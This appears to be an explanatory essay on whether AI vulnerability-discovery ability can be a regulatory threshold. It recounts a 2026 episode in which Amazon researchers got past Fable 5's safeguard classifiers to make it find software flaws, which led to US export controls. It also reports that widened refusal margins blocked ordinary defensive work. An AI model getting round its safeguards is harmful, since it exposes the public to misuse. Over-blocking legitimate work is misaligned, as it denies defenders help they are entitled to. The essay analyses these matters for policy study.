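# Whether a frontier model's ability to find software vulnerabilities can serve as a threshold for cybersecurity regulation

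## What software vulnerabilities are, and what a regulatory threshold does

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone can use to make the program do what its owner did not permit. *Software Vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly defines it as a flaw, glitch or weakness in code that an attacker could exploit. A regulatory threshold is a point on a scale, such as a driver's blood alcohol level, at which a legal duty or restriction takes effect.

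In April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic withheld its new language model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public because it was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, according to KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes*, a public radio report. In June, the US government imposed export controls on two later Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Whether the ability to find vulnerabilities is a sensible basis for regulation depends partly on what finding one involves and how much more work it takes to turn one into an attack.

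### From a flaw to an attack

Most software bugs do not affect security. Daniel Stenberg leads development of cURL, a data transfer tool used in cars, medical devices and many other products. He told radio reporters that about one in ten of the reports he received in early 2026 described a vulnerability. Most of the others described real bugs that broke something but did not give an attacker access.

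The classic example of a bug that gives an attacker access is the buffer overflow. A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for data. MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a public list of common software weaknesses, describes a program that reads a surname into a 20-character buffer without checking its length. If a user types 24 characters, the program copies all of them, and the extra characters overwrite whatever is in the neighbouring memory. Often the program just crashes. But if that memory holds the address of the next instruction to run, a user can type a longer, carefully chosen string that makes the program run the user's own instructions, and so take control of the machine.

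It takes several stages of work to get from noticing the missing check to harming anyone, and people use "found a vulnerability" loosely for almost any of them.

1. A suspected flaw. Someone reads the code and thinks the length check is missing. This may be wrong, since a check elsewhere might trim long names before they get this far.
2. A reproduced crash. Someone feeds the program a long name, it falls over, and it does so again on the next try. The bug is now a fact. Whether it matters for security is still open.
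3. A proof of concept. Someone builds an input that demonstrates a security consequence, for instance that the surplus characters really do overwrite the address of the next instruction. This is enough to convince the program's maintainers, and too little to break into anything.
4. A working exploit. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access, control or data. A working one does so dependably, on a machine with its normal defences switched on.
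5. A chain of exploits. Someone joins several vulnerabilities so that each opens the way to the next.
6. An attack on a real target. Someone picks a victim, reaches the vulnerable program on the victim's network, runs the exploit, and does something with the access before the defenders notice.

The step from proof of concept to working exploit can be long, because designers of modern systems expect buffers to overflow occasionally and build in defences. MITRE lists the usual ones. Operating systems shuffle the layout of memory, so that the attacker cannot predict which address to aim at, and they refuse to run instructions from memory meant for data. Neither defence is complete, and attackers often get round the shuffling with a second bug that leaks memory addresses. This is one reason they chain vulnerabilities together. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery.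 Defenders should adapt now*, a post from the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, describes the ability to chain findings as what turns a list of separate flaws into a working attack. A vulnerability alone "does not produce harm", according to IEEE, the engineers' association, and even a good chain needs someone willing to use it and a path to the target.

Strictly speaking, finding a vulnerability ends with the proof of concept, which shows that the flaw is real and matters for security. That is all a maintainer needs to fix it. Everything after the proof of concept is exploitation. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, made the same distinction in the radio report: "Finding bugs is not making the bugs exploitable." He added that the leading models would not build exploits for their users because of the guardrails developers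 had put on them, which leaves open what the models could do without those guardrails.

The line between finding a flaw and exploiting it is also less clear than a numbered list makes it seem. Security researchers sometimes call a fully working exploit a proof of concept. Trying to exploit a flaw is also the surest way to learn how serious it is, so anyone who gets good at judging flaws has partly learned to exploit them. A rule about "discovery" therefore has to specify which stage it means.

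Before language models, people found vulnerabilities mostly by manual review, static analysis and fuzzing. In manual review, a specialist reads the code and considers what a hostile user could send it. This is slow, and few people have the skills to do it. Static analysers scan code without running it and flag risky patterns, such as a copy with no length check, but many of the flagged lines turn out to be harmless. A fuzzer repeatedly runs the program on malformed input and saves any input that makes it crash, so the crash can be reproduced. It tends to miss flaws that cause no crash or that need a particular sequence of sensible-looking steps. With either tool, a person still had to determine whether the result was a vulnerability. These methods also missed many bugs. An AI tool flagged more than 100 further bugs in Stenberg's code after it had gone through human review and conventional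 analysers.

### Zero-days, N-days and disclosure

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about, so no fix exists. The name refers to the number of days they have had to fix it. An N-day is a publicly known vulnerability, usually with a fix that many users have not yet installed. Definitions of "zero-day" also vary. In *Google*, a news report on findings by Google's threat researchers, Greig (2026) uses the term only for flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows of them. AI developers' announcements generally use the broader definition, which also covers flaws that a friendly researcher finds and reports before attackers exploit them.

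N-days are often no less serious than zero-days, because a fix can help attackers find the flaw. They compare the old version of a program with the repaired one to see which lines changed, then work back to the flaw. They can exploit it until the victim installs the fix, and CERT-EU puts the usual patching cycle in large organisations at 30 to 60 days. Greig describes a case from early 2026 in which an AI research agent found a vulnerability in BeyondTrust software. Google's researchers saw one group of attackers using it within four days of public disclosure, and five more groups within seven.

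Coordinated disclosure is the practice of releasing a fix for a security flaw before making the flaw's details public. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainers, sometimes for a reward called a bug bounty, and the maintainers confirm it and write a fix. Finders commonly set a deadline, often 90 days, so that maintainers cannot delay indefinitely. The practice protects users only if the flaw stays secret until the fix is released and the maintainers have time to read the report. After the release, it protects only users who install the fix.

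### What the CVE catalogue and CVSS scores record

A vulnerability that becomes public usually receives an entry in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue. The non-profit MITRE launched the catalogue in 1999 with US federal sponsorship, and more than 460 organisations around the world can now issue CVE numbers, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Unveils Roadmap to Modernize CVE Program*. An entry means that a flaw exists and someone has described it, whether or not anyone has exploited it.

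Far more vulnerabilities are catalogued than are known to be exploited. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports 48,150 entries for the whole of 2025 and 97,664 for 2026 by the morning of 14 November; the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 the afternoon before. VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit about 1.4% of vulnerabilities, a share that Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) describes as stable. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a stricter list of flaws known to be exploited, and Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) cites a count of only about 200 from the year's first 95,000 or so entries, roughly 0.2%. The two shares differ sevenfold because the lists have different criteria, and neither can include exploitation that nobody has noticed. Still, the large majority of catalogued flaws seem never to hurt anyone, so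 a count of discoveries can overstate the danger.

To sort the serious from the trivial, the industry uses CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. Scores of 7.0 to 8.9 count as high and 9.0 upwards as critical. The core of it is the Base score, which covers the fixed properties of the flaw. As Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains for version 3.1 of the system, an analyst picks a value for each property from a short menu, and each value carries a numerical weight. Half the properties concern how hard the flaw is to use: whether an attack can come over a network (AV), how complex it is (AC), what privileges the attacker needs first (PR), and whether a user has to be tricked into doing something (UI). The rest concern the damage to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), meaning whether an attacker can read data, alter it,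 or shut the system down. Where the damage stays within the flawed component, the formulas are:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

The Base score is their sum, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

Suppose the surname program sits behind a public web form. Anyone can reach it without special conditions, a password or a victim to trick, so Exploitability takes its highest value, about 3.9. If an attacker can take over the machine, all three kinds of damage are high (0.56 each), Impact is about 5.9, and the flaw scores 9.8, which is rated critical. If the attacker can only crash the program, only availability suffers, Impact drops to about 3.6, and the same missing length check scores 7.5. The scores differ only because of what someone believes an exploit could achieve, and nobody may know that yet when all they have is a reproduced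 crash.

The CVSS score does not account for how many machines run the program, whether the flaw was hard to find, or whether it was new. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." Version 4.0 has optional metrics for current threats and the user's own circumstances, but until someone fills these in, the score uses the worst case for both, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the official specification. NIST has similarly given a 10.0 to flaws that vendors published without any details.

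It also matters who does the scoring. NIST used to add its own score to every entry. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in April NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer routinely add a score when the organisation that issued the number had already supplied one. It would also limit its detailed analysis to priority cases. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists these as flaws known to have been exploited, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software such as operating systems and browsers. Microsoft and Oracle are among the organisations that issue numbers, so for many flaws the only official severity score now comes from the company that made the software.

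### Three kinds of threshold

In AI regulation, a threshold, or trigger, is a measured fact about a model that brings a duty or restriction into force. The developer might have to notify a government, test the model further, guard its files against theft, or withhold it from some customers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes three kinds by what they measure: training compute, the model's capabilities, and risk.

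Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) calls such figures a proxy, and the EU law largely treats its own figure as one. The Act targets "high impact capabilities", which it defines, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out, by comparison with the most advanced models of the day. Compute is an imprecise proxy because better data, better architectures and more efficient algorithms all raise a model's abilities without raising the operation count, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*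 (2025). That paper and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* both conclude that compute is best used as a first filter to pick out models that need a closer look.

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do in tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a voluntary framework that uses capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for example, classified its model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity. Regulators could set a capability threshold at any stage from suspecting a flaw to carrying out an attack. They could test whether a model finds flaws in code, which is an early stage, whether it writes working exploits, or whether it can break into a practice network from start to finish. The choice of test would change which models the regulation covers.

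The third kind, a risk threshold, depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A hypothetical example is a ban on releasing any model that adds more than a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a cyberattack costing a billion dollars. Risk thresholds come closest to what the public cares about, but the risk is difficult to estimate. Doing so requires knowing who the attackers are, what they could already do without the model, and how fast everyone else installs fixes.

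### Four tests of a good trigger

Models above a good regulatory threshold should be clearly more dangerous than models below it, and danger should rise with whatever the threshold measures. Blood alcohol meets this standard for driving because drunker drivers crash more. The ability to find vulnerabilities meets it only if finding more or worse flaws leads to more or worse attacks. Attackers exploit only a small share of catalogued flaws, which is a reason not to assume that it does.

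Regulators also have to be able to measure whatever a threshold is based on in time to act. For an AI model, this usually means before release. It always does for an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run), because nobody can recall the copies. Attacks are excellent evidence of harm, but they happen too late to trigger regulation of the model that made them possible. Training compute meets this requirement best, because a developer can calculate it before training starts.

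The trigger must also be hard to game. Developers often run the tests themselves. A developer who wants a low result can give the model poor tools or too little time, while one selling a product to security teams may want a high result. Severity scores have the same weakness when the vendor assigns them.

A regulatory threshold should spare harmless cases. Maintainers need to find flaws in their own code, and a restriction that takes a model away from them leaves those flaws for somebody else to find. A threshold set so low that every new model crosses it also fails to separate dangerous models from safe ones.

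No trigger is likely to do well on all four tests. Expected outcome is nearly perfect on the first and very poor on the second, and training compute is roughly the reverse. Discovery capability is appealing because testers can observe it before release and it is at least somewhat related to hacking.

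## The June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

For eighteen days in June 2026, Anthropic needed a US government licence to let any foreign national use its two newest models. The Commerce Department imposed the requirement after researchers at Amazon got one of the models to find flaws in software. It was the first time the US had applied export controls to an AI model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours*. The ability to find vulnerabilities appears to have prompted the restriction, but this is uncertain because officials never published a test or a threshold.

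### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* describes it as Fable without the strict protections on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone but gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of members of Project Glasswing, its programme for vetted organisations that use its strongest models to defend software.

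Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was supposed to offer the public none of that advantage. The main barrier was a set of safeguard classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests by how dangerous they look. It treats building a chain of exploits as clearly harmful, and finding vulnerabilities as ambiguous because attackers and defenders both do it. Its classifiers also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and security professionals complained within hours that they could not get the model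 to do basic defensive work.

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. In Anthropic's scheme, a minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request in the safety margin, or occasionally an ambiguous one. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic said at launch that it probably could not make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it added other layers of defence, including monitoring for misuse and keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to help with investigations.

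### From release to shutdown

Within days, Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, supplies much of its cloud computing and competes with it in AI. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* says that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, 11 June, to share a report on the finding. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Kahn (2026), in *Fortune*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the White House himself, and that it is unclear why Amazon was testing Fable's safeguards or when it first told Anthropic. Amazon would not discuss the conversations, and a spokesperson said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

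Officials say they spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not take them down, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it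 shut off both models for everyone. Users lost Fable at about 10 p.m., three days after its release. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The shutdown also affected users the government presumably did not mean to hinder. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported that parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, lost access to Mythos 5. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access in the middle of an evaluation, according to TechSpot. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers.

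### What the Amazon report contained

Amazon's report was not public during the dispute. Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, who set up Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first bug bounties. Anthropic showed her the report privately and asked for her opinion. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, also said he had reviewed the research.

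In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with flaws already listed in the CVE catalogue and new code in which they had planted flaws. They tried Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, an older line of Anthropic models. Anthropic adds that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw it had found. Such code is normally a proof of concept, and maintainers use the same kind of code to check that a repair works.

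Finding catalogued or planted flaws is weak evidence that a model can find zero-days. Newly planted flaws are a fairer test of whether a model understands code because they cannot have been in its training data, whereas catalogued flaws, and perhaps their fixes, may have been. But the person who plants a flaw also decides how hard it is to find. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, called the flaws "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and relatively simple. That description leaves out the planted flaws, though nothing in Moussouris's account suggests that they were difficult.

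Anthropic then tested other models and reported that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also tried eight models on the exploit demonstration, and all eight reproduced what Fable 5 had done. The weakest was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model from the previous year.

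The most important evidence in this episode comes from Anthropic, the company with the most to gain from it. Anthropic ran the tests itself and published the results without the prompts, the code or the number of attempts each model needed. A tester who already knows where a flaw is can easily give a weaker model more help than someone without that knowledge would. Still, the result is plausible. After reviewing the research, Stamos saw "no unique capabilities that justify a reaction close to this", and Moussouris reached a similar view. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of practitioners agreed, although most of them had not seen the report.

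If Anthropic's results are right, the bypass in Amazon's report let users do no more than the public baseline, meaning what anyone can already do with publicly available models and tools. The results cannot show what a wider bypass of the same safeguards would have let users do, because Haiku 4.5 can match Fable 5 on one simple demonstration and still be far less capable than the model underneath those safeguards.

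### The government's case

Administration officials were worried about the underlying model. The Amazon report convinced them that jailbreaks would soon reach the model's stronger abilities, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. They also reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models.

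The fullest public defence of the order came from David Sacks, a Trump adviser and the administration's former AI czar, in a post on 13 June. His account was second-hand: he described what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the guardrails separating the consumer product from Mythos. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks said the government then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

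Other reporting supports part of this. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the government would never have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the bypass or pause access instead of dismissing the bypass as isolated. None of this contradicts Anthropic's complaint that officials gave it 90 minutes and no technical details.

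Sacks also had a fair point about consistency. Anthropic had spent two months saying publicly that Mythos was too dangerous to release, and Sacks said the company had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He argued that a jailbreak that let people operate such a weapon had to be serious. But nobody has shown that Amazon's technique did this, and Kahn reports that it did not unlock Mythos's most potent abilities, such as finding several vulnerabilities and chaining them into an attack with no human help.

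A better argument for the government applies however serious this bypass was. Safeguards were the public's only protection from a model that its own developer considered dangerous, and Anthropic thought it likely that someone would eventually find universal jailbreaks. A small breach two days after launch was some evidence that a larger one might come soon, and a government that waited for the larger one would be acting too late. The strength of that evidence depends on whether minor jailbreaks tend to lead to major ones. Anthropic's answer is that it built the safety margin to absorb minor jailbreaks, so a breach there is little evidence about the defences further in. That may be true, but Anthropic both designed the margin and classified Amazon's finding as minor.

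The background also included secret information, only some of which has become public. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos had broken into nearly all of the government's classified systems within hours. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and US Cyber Command. On 23 June an anonymous official gave the Associated Press a more cautious account, which appears in KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours during a joint exercise with intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

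The two versions differ by the several stages of work between finding a flaw and breaking in through it. The official's version is still alarming, because these systems are among the best defended in the country. Warner spoke the day before the order, and TechSpot calls his claim the most cited explanation for how fast the administration moved. But the link between his claim and the order is inferred from their timing, and the test involved Mythos without Fable's safeguards.

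Semafor also reported, again from an anonymous source, that the White House suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the Fable jailbreak. Semafor's later report, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), describes US concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely tied to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. If these concerns influenced the order, they would help explain why it covered Mythos 5, which Amazon's bypass of Fable does not explain by itself.

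Politics may also have influenced the export controls. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Sacks denied any link between this dispute and the export controls. Warner, who accepts that some models may warrant export restrictions, said the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about its motives. The public evidence does not settle whether security fears, ill will or both motivated the controls.

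### The objections from security experts

Moussouris called the order heavy-handed and misguided. She argued mainly that Fable had done ordinary defensive work. Defenders find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and a model that cannot help find flaws is not much use for the other steps. She concluded that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour described in the report, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She also expected many foreign and open-weight models, which US export controls could not restrict, to match Fable and Mythos within months.

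Moussouris had seen this kind of mistake before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among dozens of countries on arms and dual-use exports, added controls on "intrusion software" worded so broadly that they also covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. She spent years in the US expert group that renegotiated the text to exempt defensive work.

Anthropic chose Moussouris to review the report, and her company sells help with handling vulnerabilities. She also sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee, which makes her an unlikely partisan critic, though an administration source told Axios that officials regarded her as a "radical Democrat". More importantly, nobody has publicly contradicted her description of what the researchers did. Her conclusion is more open to dispute, because an answer that helps defenders can still do harm. Kahn notes that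 an attacker could use the same technique to spot flaws.

On Sunday, 14 June, Stamos and other security leaders published an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the order. SC Media gives its title as "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". The letter had more than 80 signatories by the next day and later more than 100, including staff from Nvidia, Adobe and Google. The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into weapons, but "not uniquely good". They said GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and Kimi could all reproduce the results in question. They also said it was dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders while adversaries were advancing quickly.

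The letter conflates the claim that Amazon's results were nothing special with the claim that the Mythos models themselves are nothing special. The first deserves more trust because it fits everything known about the report. Anthropic disputes the second, as does the letter's lead author, Stamos, in part. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he said that only Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attack chains. He said that Fable could not do this, and that nobody could give it the whole Linux kernel and ask for all the security bugs. His defence of Fable therefore depends on its safeguards holding, which officials had come to doubt.

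### How the controls came off

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day for two weeks. A week after the order, Axios asked President Trump whether he saw the company as a national security threat. He replied, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe."

The government eased the controls on Mythos 5 first. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" in addressing the risks and no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff, or to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US companies and government agencies, and he reserved the right to change it at any time. Fable 5 stayed under full restriction. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concerns.

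On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. As the technical part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give too little detail to help an attacker. The figure does not measure how well Fable resists techniques that nobody has tried yet.

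The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic admits this and promises to refine the classifier, but has not said how many more requests it blocks. Moussouris was therefore half right, since Anthropic could stop the behaviour, or nearly so, but doing so hindered defenders as she had predicted.

The public probably gained little safety in return. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 finding, and publicly available models can do so without a bypass. Someone who wanted only those flaws could therefore still find them. The classifier may still help by blocking a bypass that a more skilled attacker might have developed further.

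Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of the old safeguards, whose weakness had prompted the order.

The rest of the settlement concerned conduct. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He kept the power to reimpose restrictions if the company fell short or circumstances changed. Anthropic published its own, longer list:

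- It will give government testers early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the testing.
- It will promptly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will dedicate teams and computing power to joint security research.
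- It will work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

It also began drafting a common scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5. None of these terms limits a future model's ability to find vulnerabilities.

### What the trigger was

The flaws in Amazon's report cannot have triggered the controls on their own, because other models could find them and Commerce did not restrict those models. A rule that restricted any model able to find such flaws would have covered Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and quite possibly every leading model on the market.

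The bypass explains the timing much better than the model's capabilities do. Officials already knew what the underlying model could do, since Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview's abilities in April and government testers had worked on Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Amazon's report then gave officials new evidence that the safeguards could be bypassed. Sacks said the administration had asked for a fix, which Anthropic eventually made.

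But every AI company's safeguards can be bypassed. Anthropic argued that if narrow jailbreaks were generally grounds for recalling a model, leading developers would essentially have to stop releasing new ones. The government did not apply that standard to anyone else. An administration official explained to Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration first. On this account, the government chose which model to restrict based on its underlying ability, and the jailbreak prompted it to act when it did.

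The government also seems to have considered who could use the models. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it returned four days before the controls on Fable 5 ended because the government had approved its users by name. In July, members of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, about Jassy's reported call. Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He said CAISI carries out such assessments, but no one at the hearing gave any figures.

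The most likely trigger, then, was the prospect that people the government had not approved would gain access to Mythos-level ability. This is an inference, because Lutnick's letter cited a legal risk and gave no technical finding. Such a trigger also differs from a threshold based on finding vulnerabilities. Mythos-level ability includes finding them, but Stamos considered the ability to build attacks from them the unique part, and that part also best fits Sacks's talk of a cyberweapon. Officials have not said whether a model would reach the bar by finding enough flaws, writing working exploits or breaking into a practice network. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that the department could publish a formal control once it has worked out which technical parameters concern it. When the controls on Fable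 5 ended, other developers knew that Mythos was above the bar, but they had no way to measure their own models against it.

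## The case for regulating models that can find serious unknown flaws

The June order left other developers guessing what threshold applied. A published discovery threshold would have removed that uncertainty. The simplest version would cover any model that finds serious zero-days in widely used, well-maintained software in pre-release tests, even if rival models could do the same. Several AI developers have included a similar threshold in their voluntary rules. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted models partly because of the flaws those models could find.

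### Why the line might belong at discovery

An attacker can get into many networks with a stolen password or an old, unpatched flaw. Careful organisations close off those routes, so an attacker usually needs a zero-day to break into their software. Someone has to find that zero-day before anyone can write an exploit for it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's voluntary rules for dangerous capabilities, describes novel attacks, including those that use new zero-days, as generally the most serious threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce".

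Discoveries of serious unknown flaws were scarce largely because few people could make them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report testing a new model from Anthropic, their employer, on this work. They gave Mythos Preview a program's source code and a short request to find a vulnerability, and ran many copies at once, each concentrating on a different file. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look overnight for flaws that would let them run code on someone else's machine, and had a working exploit by morning.

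These are a company's claims about its own product. If they are roughly right, though, the supply of skilled labour no longer limits the search for flaws. A human specialist takes years to train and can read only so much code. Once a developer releases a model with the same skill, every customer can immediately run as many copies as they can afford. Carlini and colleagues add that Anthropic did not set out to build a hacking model, and that the ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised. A regulator who watched only products built for hacking would therefore miss such a model.

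Tests before release can also reveal a model's ability to find unknown flaws, whereas investigators may never learn which model helped with an attack. A zero-day found during testing is unusually clear evidence of skill because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, an undiscovered flaw cannot have been in the model's training data. For memory errors such as buffer overflows, a standard checking tool can also confirm that the bug is real without relying on anyone's opinion.

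Nobody can recall an open-weight model or a stolen one, so a mistake about its abilities is permanent. This argument for regulation is weaker for models that stay on the developer's own servers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's rules, rates cyber misuse of such models as relatively low-stakes, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse and the developer can then withdraw the model. Withdrawal would stop further misuse of the model, but someone who had already used it to find ten zero-days would still have them.

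Thieves can also steal a model before its developer releases it, so a threshold that applies only at release would come too late. OpenAI's framework therefore requires tighter security for the most capable models while they are still in development.

There is a separate case for keeping the threshold fixed instead of raising it as public models improve. Many developers judge a new model by how much it adds to existing AI systems. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, warn in passing that this can gradually normalise intolerable risks. If each model is only slightly better than the last, none stands out as dangerous. OpenAI's framework guards against this, at least on paper, by measuring new risks against what was already possible with the tools available in, for example, 2021. However, a fixed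 threshold can become outdated. A level that picks out one or two models this year may cover most of the market next year, and a regulator would then have to restrict all of them or concede that the threshold was wrong.

### What the developers' thresholds require

OpenAI has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. Both concern severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

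OpenAI rates a model High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It gives two examples: automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". The second example requires both discovery and exploitation, so a model that finds flaws but cannot exploit them does not fit it, though such a model might still fit the general definition if finding flaws were the bottleneck. OpenAI must protect a High model against theft, have safeguards against misuse before releasing it, and have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company.

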